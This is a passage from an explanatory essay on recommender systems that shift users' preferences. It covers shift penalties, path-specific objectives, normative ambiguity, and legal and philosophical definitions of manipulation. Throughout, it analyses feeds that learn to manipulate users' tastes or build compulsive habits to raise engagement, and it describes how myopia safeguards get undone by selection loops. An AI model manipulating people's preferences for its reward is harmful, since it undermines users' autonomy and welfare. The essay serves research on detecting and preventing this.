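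The inferred preferences depend on the assumed rule. Carroll and colleagues argue that inferring preferences from choices would be too difficult without one. But under this rule, anything that makes Maria choose clips looks like a preference for clips, even if autoplay has only made them more tempting. Carroll and colleagues concede that their "preferences" describe behaviour in the moment and are poorly suited to describing what people want in the long term.

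### Measuring the distance from a safe course

The next step is to compare the forecast with "safe shifts", meaning courses of preference that the designers trust not to be particularly harmful. Let $\pi$ be the new feed, $x_t^\pi$ the item Maria chooses from it, $u_t^\pi$ the preferences she develops while using it, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences she would have had on the safe course. The distance between the two courses is

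$$D(u^\pi, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\pi \cdot u_t^\pi - x_t^\pi \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The formula measures how much less Maria would have valued her choices on the new feed with her safe preferences. For example, if in June she picks a gossip video that is worth 0.9 to her but would have been worth only 0.2 with her safe preferences, that choice adds 0.7 to the distance. If she also comes to love opera but keeps choosing furniture videos that she would have valued just as much with her safe preferences, the new taste adds nothing.

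Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$, which they call a very crude choice because people's tastes change anyway. The other is what they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes Maria would undergo if she could take in all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed. Nobody has data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the preferences she would develop with a recommender that picks content at random, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Whether either is a suitable baseline is disputed.

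The system then trains on engagement minus a multiple of each distance. After rearranging and rescaling, its objective is to maximize

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\pi \cdot u_t^\pi + \nu_1\, x_t^\pi \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\pi \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

The system now scores well when Maria's choices suit her current preferences, her initial preferences and those she would have developed with a random feed. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the two baselines count. Carroll and colleagues set both to 1, which is equivalent to subtracting a third of each distance from engagement. They describe the combination as a way of hedging their bets about how harmful or beneficial a preference shift is.

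### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because nobody can directly check estimates of real people's preferences. They adapted the users' behaviour from Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. The simulated users expect future slates to resemble the current one and adjust their tastes to suit. They give their present preferences a weight of 0.9, so their mindset is inflexible by that theory's standards.

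Preferences in the simulation are directions on a circle. Users start near 130° but behave more predictably near 80° and especially near 270°. With random recommendations, most drift towards 80°. The unpenalized long-horizon system drives them towards 270°, where it can satisfy them most reliably. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user whose preferences have moved there, but cos 140°, or about −0.77, to someone still at 130°.

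The table shows how well each system's recommendations served users according to three sets of preferences. Here Carroll and colleagues gave the systems perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change.

| | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural-shift preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
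| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but it used content that users would have had no use for if their tastes had stayed the same or changed naturally. The penalty removed most of this effect. It also reduced engagement by 30% relative to the unpenalized long-horizon system, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Engagement was only about 8% lower than with the unpenalized myopic system, which is closer to what platforms have traditionally used.

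The high sum in the last row is weaker evidence of a benefit to users than it looks, because that system was trained to maximize this sum. It shows that the training worked, but it shows a benefit to users only if the sum is a good measure of their welfare. The distance formula can also give negative values. The penalized system's distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so its content suited users' old tastes better than their current ones. If Maria had lost interest in gossip for her own reasons, this objective would still, to some extent, favour offering it to her.

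Real designers wouldn't know how preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training using only the network that had learned from slates and choices. The penalized long-horizon system did almost as well as before, with a true sum of 15.52. The network's estimates also correctly ranked it above the unpenalized system. However, the estimated sum for the unpenalized system was much too high, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. Measured by natural-shift preferences, that system's estimated score was 1.48 when the true score was −1.83. A designer who relied on that estimate would have thought the feed suited users' natural tastes moderately well, when it went against them.

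The conditions were also favourable. Half of the training data came from a recommender that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time, so the network had much more evidence about what a random feed does than an ordinary platform's log would contain. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which may not happen in every real setting.

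### Changes that people want

A shift penalty can discourage changes that users would welcome. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that designers have to know people's preferences about their own preferences. If Maria wishes she liked opera and the feed helps her learn to like it, a penalty based on her initial tastes counts that success against the feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete and that their method will penalize some harmless feeds. They suggest treating a large distance from the listed shifts as a reason to investigate.

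By contrast, one of the long-term rewards that Wang and colleagues describe at Pinterest is for engagement with content unlike any of a user's established interests. The system doubles the weight of training examples in which this happens, because the company believes that people who find new uses for the site are more likely to keep coming back. In a live experiment, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. The system also penalizes posts that people open and abandon within about a second, but it does not penalize changes in taste. If Maria took up pottery because of Pinterest, the company's objective would reward the system for a change that a penalty based on her initial preferences would discourage.

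### Removing the incentive instead

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer giving no incentive, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. A shift penalty can give the system an incentive to preserve preferences. If a persuasive documentary would change Maria's mind, a penalized system may do better by not showing it to her.

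The simplest way to remove the incentive is to train the system myopically, on immediate reward alone. Krueger and colleagues found that this safeguard is easy to undo by accident. In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which lost half a point immediately but earned a full point in the next round. Programs trained only on the immediate reward avoided that action, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that regularly replaced the worst-scoring programs with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often began to choose that action for the later gain, although the reward hadn't changed.

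A company could create a similar loop by training myopic rankers and keeping whichever version performs best in a long trial. Pinterest's trials, for example, last three or four weeks and measure how many users come back. Krueger and colleagues tried to break the loop by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program would benefit from its investment. This worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news feed.

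Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more precise method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are an example. Their method lets a system pursue its goal but gives it no credit for anything it achieves by changing the delicate part.

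They illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot can clear the path by pushing that person into the river. An ordinary robot pushes the person in. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. On that assumption the short way earns nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way, because it can respond to changes it had no reason to cause.

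For a recommender, the objective is to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

where $U$ is total engagement and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course that the user's preferences would take under some default action $\bar a$. Suppose the default is that Maria's preferences stay as they are today. In the earlier example, 100 gossip videos now count as 30 expected clicks instead of 57, while 100 furniture videos still count as 40. The system shows her furniture. It has nothing to gain from giving her a taste for gossip, and nothing to lose if she acquires one elsewhere.

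Designers still need a baseline to calculate this. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted recommender, writing down a rule for how preferences normally develop, or holding preferences fixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if preferences are held fixed and Maria becomes interested in politics on her own, a system relying on an old model of her will keep showing her very little of it. Updating the model regularly would solve this, but each update would also include any changes that the feed had caused unintentionally. When effects build up over several steps, designers can't learn from experiments alone what Maria's engagement would have been on the default course. They would need a simulation or further assumptions, much as they do for a shift penalty.

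### Why a myopic feed can still change people

A system may change preferences as a side effect, even if it has no incentive to change them. Suppose Maria has a 40% chance of clicking on furniture videos and a 38% chance of clicking on gossip, and each video she sees raises the chance for its subject by one percentage point. A myopic system, which considers only the next click, shows her furniture because 40 is more than 38. After 20 videos, the figures are 60% and 38%. The gap has grown from two points to 22, and she has seen no gossip. If the starting figures had been reversed, the system would have shown her only gossip.

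*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) studies this process mathematically. It measures how far a user's interests have moved from their starting point and examines whether that distance can grow without limit. The myopic system in Carroll and colleagues' simulation also pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same limitation when they tested their own method in a simulated news feed where users become more interested in whatever they see. All three versions of the baseline slowed the drift in users' interests without much loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. Their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert is unlikely to do harm. They note that this condition could fail because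 the content that most interests someone, given their present view of the world, may also radicalize them. A shift penalty can discourage such harm because it applies to the shift whether or not the system had an incentive to cause it.

### No test on real users

No published study since 2022 appears to have given real users a feed trained with a shift penalty, though later work has come close in some respects. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024) trained recommenders to balance clicks against harm as users' interests change, but tested them in a partly synthetic setting based on film data. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) used real Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that, among users whose preferences had changed, a measure of how hard it is to change them rose over time. That study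 did not test a penalty, and a trend in ratings can't show that Amazon's recommendations caused the rise.

One reason for the gap is that researchers have limited access to platforms. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023) notes that evaluating such algorithms on people depends on large commercial platforms. Access alone wouldn't show whether a shift was harmful. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which Carroll co-wrote, acknowledges that anyone who applies these techniques will still have to argue about values to decide that.

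The random baseline, at least, resembles a large experiment on real users. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports that an Indian platform similar to TikTok gave 2 million users random posts and left 6 million with the usual ranking. Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35% among users with the random feed, and those most affected said they spent more time on other apps. Carroll and colleagues' simulated users couldn't switch to another app, because they had to choose an item at every step. For real people, the "natural" course may therefore include a lot of time on another platform's personalized feed.

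Kalra also surveyed over 8,000 users and found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. On that measure, the usual ranking had not moved people away from the random baseline. But everyone had used the personalized feed before the experiment began, and a feed might change more than political attitudes. A platform could test the shift penalty by running a similar experiment with a third group whose feed is ranked with the penalty. It would ask people in all three groups, before and after, what they want to see. The 2 million users with random posts were only 1% of the Indian platform's audience, so testing even a costly feed need not cost a large company much.

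## The view that no single objective can handle changing preferences

A shift penalty requires designers to decide which baseline to trust. Three of the four researchers who proposed the penalty in 2022 later took up the more general question of which preferences a system should try to satisfy when people's preferences can change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and find that each one either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often does nothing.

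### Rewards that change with the person

Engineers usually describe an AI system's task as a decision process. The system starts in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, reaches a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $R(s, a, s')$. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions. An action can now change the person as well as the world, with probabilities

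$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. A gossip video that Maria's feed shows her in March might be worth 1 by her January preferences and 8 by her June preferences. The mathematics doesn't determine which number to use.

To evaluate a policy $\pi$ from one point of view, we hold $\theta$ fixed and add up the rewards over the horizon, $H$, which is the number of steps the system takes into account:

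$$V_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_\theta(s_0, a_0, s_1) + \dots + R_\theta(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)\right]$$

A process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy maximizes this total for every $\theta$ that the person could come to have. Maria's tastes can change a great deal without creating ambiguity, as long as she would prefer the same feed whichever tastes she came to have. Ambiguity arises if, for example, she would choose one feed for the whole period in January and a different one in June.

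### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. He is a conspiracy theorist at the next step if it shows them, and returns to his original outlook if it does nothing. He values the two actions as follows.

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
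| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step, so the running total is −100, 0, 100, 200, 300. Doing nothing scores 10 at every step, so the running total is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50. Influencing Bob gives the higher total from the third step onwards.

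The verdict changes if we use one outlook to score all five steps.

| Total over five steps | Bob's preferences at each step | Original outlook | Conspiracy theorist's outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 50 | 50 | −500 |
| Always show them | 300 | −500 | 500 |

The process is normatively ambiguous because the two outlooks favour opposite policies. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement use something like the first column, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. Such a system would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even though he objected at the start.

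This result could be defended on the grounds that Bob is satisfied for four steps out of five, but the same objective can also favour influence that a person never wants. Carroll and colleagues construct a case that we can apply to Maria's feed. When she is calm, an ordinary post is worth 5 to her and an alarming one 0. An alarming post leaves her agitated, which makes every post worth 20 more (25 for an ordinary one and 20 for an alarming one) until an ordinary post calms her down. She prefers ordinary posts in both moods. Yet if she starts calm, three ordinary posts earn 15, while two alarming posts followed by an ordinary one earn 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective favours alarming her because it treats scores from her two moods as amounts on a single scale. Whether scores from different moods can be meaningfully compared is disputed.

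### Locking in the starting point

Designers could avoid rewarding the system for changing Bob's mind by scoring every step by his initial preferences. The system then leaves him alone if he starts with his original outlook, but keeps showing him conspiracy theories if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If he later loses interest in them for some other reason, the system will try to convert him back, whatever he now says he wants. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again every few months might not help, because he will give the same answer as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

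Scoring a system by people's initial preferences can even lead it to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then loses 10 units per step as measured by his new preferences.

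### Eight objectives

The table lists all eight objectives. "Natural" preferences are those the person would have had if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfying the preferences the person has at each step | The system gains by giving people preferences that earn higher scores |
| Final reward | A course of events that the person approves of at the end | The system can use any means to win approval, and it gains by converting Bob even with a horizon of one step |
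| Initial reward | Satisfying the preferences the person started with | It locks people in, or pushes the would-be poet into a life he hates |
| Natural-shift reward | Satisfying the person's natural preferences | It gives up on improving on the natural course, and still pushes the would-be poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Satisfying preferences at each step, using only policies that keep them on their natural course | Often the only such policy is to do nothing |
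| Myopic reward | Satisfying the person at the next step only | It can favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Satisfying one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Designers must know which set is correct, and pursuing it can still lead people away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability ("ParetoUD") | Policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could have | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

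The 2022 shift penalty combines the real-time, initial and natural-shift objectives, and its weights are still a decision about whose judgement counts.

The last objective also requires the system to choose, from the policies that pass, one that no other passing policy improves on for one outlook without being worse for another. This objective allows some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

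For Bob, only doing nothing passes, because any conspiracy theory makes things worse by his original outlook. This verdict seems right, but the rule isn't neutral between outlooks. It always permits doing nothing, even though doing nothing for five steps scores −500 for Bob the conspiracy theorist. It also gives a veto to every person Bob could become, so a system that can change him in more ways faces more vetoes. It isn't clear what "doing nothing" means for a feed. Researchers have compared feeds to chronological order, to random posts and to having no platform at all. Like Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, this approach avoids taking sides between a person's outlooks, so it gives little guidance when they conflict.

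### Looking further ahead

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 videos to give Maria a new taste, a system trained on ten-video sessions can't learn to do it.

A longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from influencing preferences. It gains nothing by converting Bob if it looks only two steps ahead, but it does gain if it looks three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

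But a longer horizon can also account for later harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the feed less later. A system optimized only for the next click will recommend it anyway, which a longer horizon may prevent. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

These effects can combine so that influencing a person produces more reward than leaving them alone only over horizons of middling length. In one constructed example, influence produces a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Leaving the person alone produces 1 per step. The total from influence is lower over 5 steps (4 against 5) but higher over 6 (10 against 6), and it stays higher until 16 steps, when it is 15 against 16. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore create an incentive to influence the person, while lengthening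 it to 16 would remove that incentive. A designer who extended the horizon to get rid of clickbait might give the system a reason to build compulsive habits instead.

Even a very long horizon discourages only harms that eventually reduce the reward. If Maria loses touch with friends and spends more time on the app as a result, engagement goes up, so maximizing engagement does not discourage the loss.

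It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. YouTube's 2016 system appeared to make one choice at a time, but it chose each video by predicted watch time for the session, which depended on what the system would show next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly retrains such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, it will end up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

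### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised and has more energy, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. These are the same numbers as in Bob's case, and the two processes are mathematically identical.

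Many people would still want the system to leave Bob alone, and at least some would want it to nudge Diana. No objective that uses only the numbers can do both. This is Carroll and colleagues' most general argument, because it doesn't depend on the faults of any of the eight objectives. It doesn't prove that no objective could work, because a fuller description might distinguish the cases, for instance by recording that Bob's new outlook rests on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept this but doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a social media feed, which may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

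Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, trace the problem to preference rankings, which record what people want but not why. Maria's ranking may change in the same way whether she stops watching gossip because she has decided it is unkind or because the feed has made her crave political arguments. Edelman and colleagues propose richer models of value that would distinguish a change someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure, but they acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

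### Parfit's problem and Pettigrew's reply

Philosophers discussed this problem long before recommender systems existed. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit considered whether people could evaluate their lives without taking the viewpoint of any particular moment. He concluded that they could not in practice, because people always evaluate their lives at some particular time. Parfit also discussed a "present-aim theory", on which it is rational to follow one's current aims without giving special weight to future ones. This theory is close to the initial-reward objective, which risks lock-in. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change.

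Richard Pettigrew offers a more constructive view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Pettigrew's proposal is that a person deciding what to do should take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Applied to Bob's five steps, with weight $w$ on his original outlook, doing nothing is worth

$$50w - 500(1-w)$$

and showing him conspiracy theories is worth

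$$-500w + 500(1-w)$$

Doing nothing is better only if $w$ is above about 0.65. With equal weights, the system should convert him. The theory therefore gives an answer in every case, but only once someone has set the weights.

Carroll and colleagues regard this as significant progress but doubt that the weights could guide a plan with many steps. Suppose Bob always gives 70% of the weight to his current outlook. He will choose to be left alone while he has his original outlook, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he will choose more conspiracy theories. If he reassesses the weights at every step, he again locks in whatever he currently prefers. His scores may also already include such weights, since his −100 could reflect how little he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist.

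Relying on the judgment of future selves also requires care when someone else is influencing them. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Pettigrew objected in 2022 that the nudge may have manipulated that judgment, and suggested asking whether people approve both before and after. Unambiguous desirability extends this test to a long series of actions. A feed that gives Maria a love of opera would pass Pettigrew's test if she welcomed the idea in January and was still glad in June.

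### Limits on how preferences may change

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will influence people and tries to set limits. It treats a person's well-being as something a system can only estimate, and lets the system pursue that estimate under five conditions:

- **Inner coherence:** the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values should not conflict too much.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end of the period, the person should not wish that things had gone differently.
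- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences should stay within a set distance of a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system should not be expected to make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

The conditions can help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which their numbers could not do. Showing Bob false conspiracy theories would violate epistemic integrity, while persuading Diana to exercise would not. Both cases would pass a test of reflective endorsement alone, since Bob is glad in the end.

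Bounded influence comes closest to the shift penalty, but it sets a limit instead of trading influence off against engagement. If $\theta_t$ now stands for the person's preferences, the gap between a policy $\pi$ and a baseline policy $\pi_0$ at time $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. The sum of these gaps must not exceed a budget $B$, and no single gap may exceed $\delta_{\max}$.

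Suppose Maria's interest in politics would stay at 20 on a 100-point scale under the baseline, and her feed raises it by 1 point a week for ten weeks. The gaps add up to 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55. If her interest then stays at 30, each further week adds 10 to the total, although nothing is changing. Any lasting change will exceed the budget if the period is long enough. The cap on single gaps is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline instead. With a cap of 10, Maria's interest could jump by 10 points in a week but could not rise by 11 over ten years. The formula also compares averages, so a feed with an even chance of moving her interest to 0 or 40 would show no gap. Designers could probably fix these problems by limiting the change from week to week and comparing the whole range of outcomes.

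The proposal also leaves open value judgements about how to separate the layers of preference, how to measure conflict or factual error, how much of each to tolerate, and which baseline to use. Its suggested baselines are minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. It includes the caveat that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. If Maria were on her way to scrolling for four hours a day, a feed that helped her cut back would count as an unwanted influence under that baseline.

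## The view that manipulation lies in the method, not the result

Bob the conspiracy theorist and Diana the reluctant exerciser have identical numbers, yet many people object only to what the system does to Bob. A natural explanation is that the system changes Bob's mind with falsehoods. Many philosophers and legal scholars think that influence is manipulative because of how it works, whatever its result. If they are right, we can't use a welfare criterion or a shift penalty to determine whether a feed manipulates its users, since both depend only on results.

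The false notification about a waiting friend led Maria to a video she enjoyed. A truthful notification about the same video could have given her an equally pleasant evening. Both evenings would score the same on measures of her enjoyment and of how far her tastes moved, even though only the false notification tricked her.

People can also be harmed without being manipulated. If Maria subscribes to a channel that streams furniture auctions all night, knowing that she will stay up and feel awful at work, the channel harms her without deceiving her.

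An economist might reply that being tricked is itself a loss, so the two evenings aren't equally good for her. That may be true, but the economist would have to work out which notification tricked her before including the loss in a welfare measure, and the measure can't be used to work that out.

### Four elements and one definition

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger discuss four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

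A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram of what affects what and checking for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the person's mind. In a long-horizon feed, the path runs from a recommendation to Maria's tastes and then to her later clicks. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because the system may have too little data to act on it. A system can also manipulate without an incentive, since even an untrained system acting at random could happen to do so.

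Intent separates such accidents from a systematic pattern. Carroll and colleagues count a system as intending something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is how unaware people are of the ways the system is trying to change them. Harm is the only one of the four that concerns the result, and Carroll and colleagues note that apparent manipulation isn't always harmful. For example, making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, partly through inertia, and many people approve of it.

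In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) counts influence as manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage people's ability to reflect on a choice and weigh it up. He objects that such influence fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, whatever they end up choosing, and that it may lead them to choices that serve the manipulator instead of themselves.

### Three features of a feed

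The table applies these ideas to autoplay, infinite scroll, and a ranking model that engineers trained on watch time but did not design to persuade anyone. It leaves out harm, which in all three cases depends on the user and on what the feature replaces.

| | Autoplay | Infinite scroll | Ranking trained on watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The company gains from longer sessions | The company gains from longer sessions | The system's reward rises with watch time |
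| Intent | Designers' plans and trials may show it | Designers' plans and trials may show it | Disputed |
| Covertness | Users see the feature but may misjudge its effect | Users may not notice that a stopping point is missing | Even the engineers may not know what the ranking exploits |
| Reflective choice | Engaged if Maria turned the feature on herself, much less if it was the default | No natural moment to decide whether to go on | Depends on why the recommendations work |

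The result of Sunstein's test depends on how much reflection counts as "sufficient", because nearly everything people enjoy engages their reflection only now and then. Infinite scroll seems to fail the test most clearly, but novels also let people continue from page to page without prompting them to decide whether to go on. A feed that paused every twenty minutes, roughly as a novel has chapters, would be easier to defend. Emotional appeals raise the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may persuade people without telling them anything new and don't seem clearly manipulative.

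The ranking is harder to judge. Suppose the system learns that people who have watched six episodes of a ten-part series usually finish it, and begins to recommend long series. Some viewers finish because the series is good. Others have lost interest but finish because they don't want to waste the hours they have already put in, a mistake economists call the sunk cost fallacy. Under Sunstein's test, the recommendation would be manipulative only in the second case. But the system's calculation and the log entries are the same in both, so an investigator would have to ask viewers why they carried on.

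### What the user has to be unaware of

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They call the influence persuasion if Maria knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't agree. They leave open what exactly she must be unaware of for the influence to count as manipulation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering people towards an objective hidden from them. A feed might not meet this definition if everyone knows that its goal is engagement. The hidden element could instead be the method, such as the ranking formula. X publishes its formula, though few users will have read it, and reading it wouldn't explain why a given post appealed to them.

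A third thing a company might hide is its app's effect on the user, which behavioural economists can measure. If Maria predicts that she will watch for 20 minutes and then watches for 40, she has misjudged that effect. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment underestimated their temptation in this way. But people also misjudge how many pistachios they will eat, though nobody has hidden anything from them. A wrong forecast therefore shows that a user was unaware of an effect, but not that the company hid it.

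Now suppose that Maria knows exactly what autoplay will do. She plans to stop after one clip, foresees that she won't, and doesn't. The influence isn't covert, but in the afternoon she doesn't agree to it. Coercion is a poor description, because a coercer leaves someone only one acceptable option, and Maria can put down her phone. A definition of manipulation based on covertness can therefore cover only people who don't understand their self-control problems. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

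### Whether a trained system can intend anything

Many definitions of manipulation between people require intent, so they seem to fit a ranking system badly. The system adjusts millions of numbers until its predictions improve. Its engineers may have wanted only to show people videos they would watch. If neither the system nor the engineers meant to exploit anyone, it is hard to say who did the manipulating.

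Some researchers reply that intent can be defined by how a system behaves, without any claim about its inner life. Ashton's basic definition, which draws on criminal law, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, could observe whether the result occurred, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. A feed that gives Maria a taste for gossip meets the first and last conditions. The other two are doubtful, because the feed observes her clicks and not her tastes, and many systems learn which actions are rewarded without making an explicit forecast that an outsider could inspect.

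Carroll and colleagues suggest another method, which doesn't require looking inside the system. They would check whether it behaves differently when its actions have different effects on the world. For example, we could retrain the long-horizon feed that gave Maria a taste for gossip on simulated users whose tastes never change. If the retrained system switched to furniture, we would have good reason to think that the original showed gossip in order to change her tastes. This is close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for user tampering and has the same weakness. Nobody can stop real people's tastes from changing, so the test needs simulated users, and its result is only as reliable as the simulation. The test also would not count the myopic feed that narrowed Maria's interests as a side effect as manipulative, because that feed would have shown her furniture either way.

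Another reply focuses on the people responsible for the system rather than the system itself. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes attributing to a system the intentions of its designers or users, or the purpose of the product. Failing that, a court could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as it does in negligence cases. A company that learns in a trial that a new ranking keeps teenagers up until two in the morning, and releases it anyway, can hardly defend itself by arguing that the algorithm had no intentions.

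We could also define manipulation without intent. Carroll and colleagues think this would include too much, since a system trying out random recommendations might covertly harm someone once by accident. But a rule can deal with accidents in other ways, such as excusing companies that took reasonable precautions. In finance, American law requires intent for market manipulation, but British law does not.

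### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, which analyses the ban and the European Commission's guidelines on it, lists the conditions for the ban to apply. The system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

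The guidelines don't require anyone to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". They define manipulative techniques as ones that exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. A company can avoid the ban if the effect was incidental and the company took appropriate preventive measures. The ban also protects people who know about a technique but can't resist it, so it could protect the Maria who foresees what autoplay will do to her.

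The ban therefore depends on both method and result. The false notification that led Maria to an enjoyable video would be lawful under this article because it did her no significant harm. It might still break Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users.

A measure of self-control problems could help to prove the distortion. Suppose a platform turned autoplay on for some users at random, and they exceeded their planned viewing time by 15 minutes a day more than other users did. This would be evidence that autoplay led them to decisions they would not otherwise have made. If they had also failed to predict the extra time, that would suggest the decisions were poorly informed. Significant harm would be harder to prove, since 15 unplanned minutes a day may do most people little harm. But cumulative effects,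 scale, duration and the vulnerability of those affected also count under the guidelines, so a regulator could point to years of small harms or to large harms among a few people.

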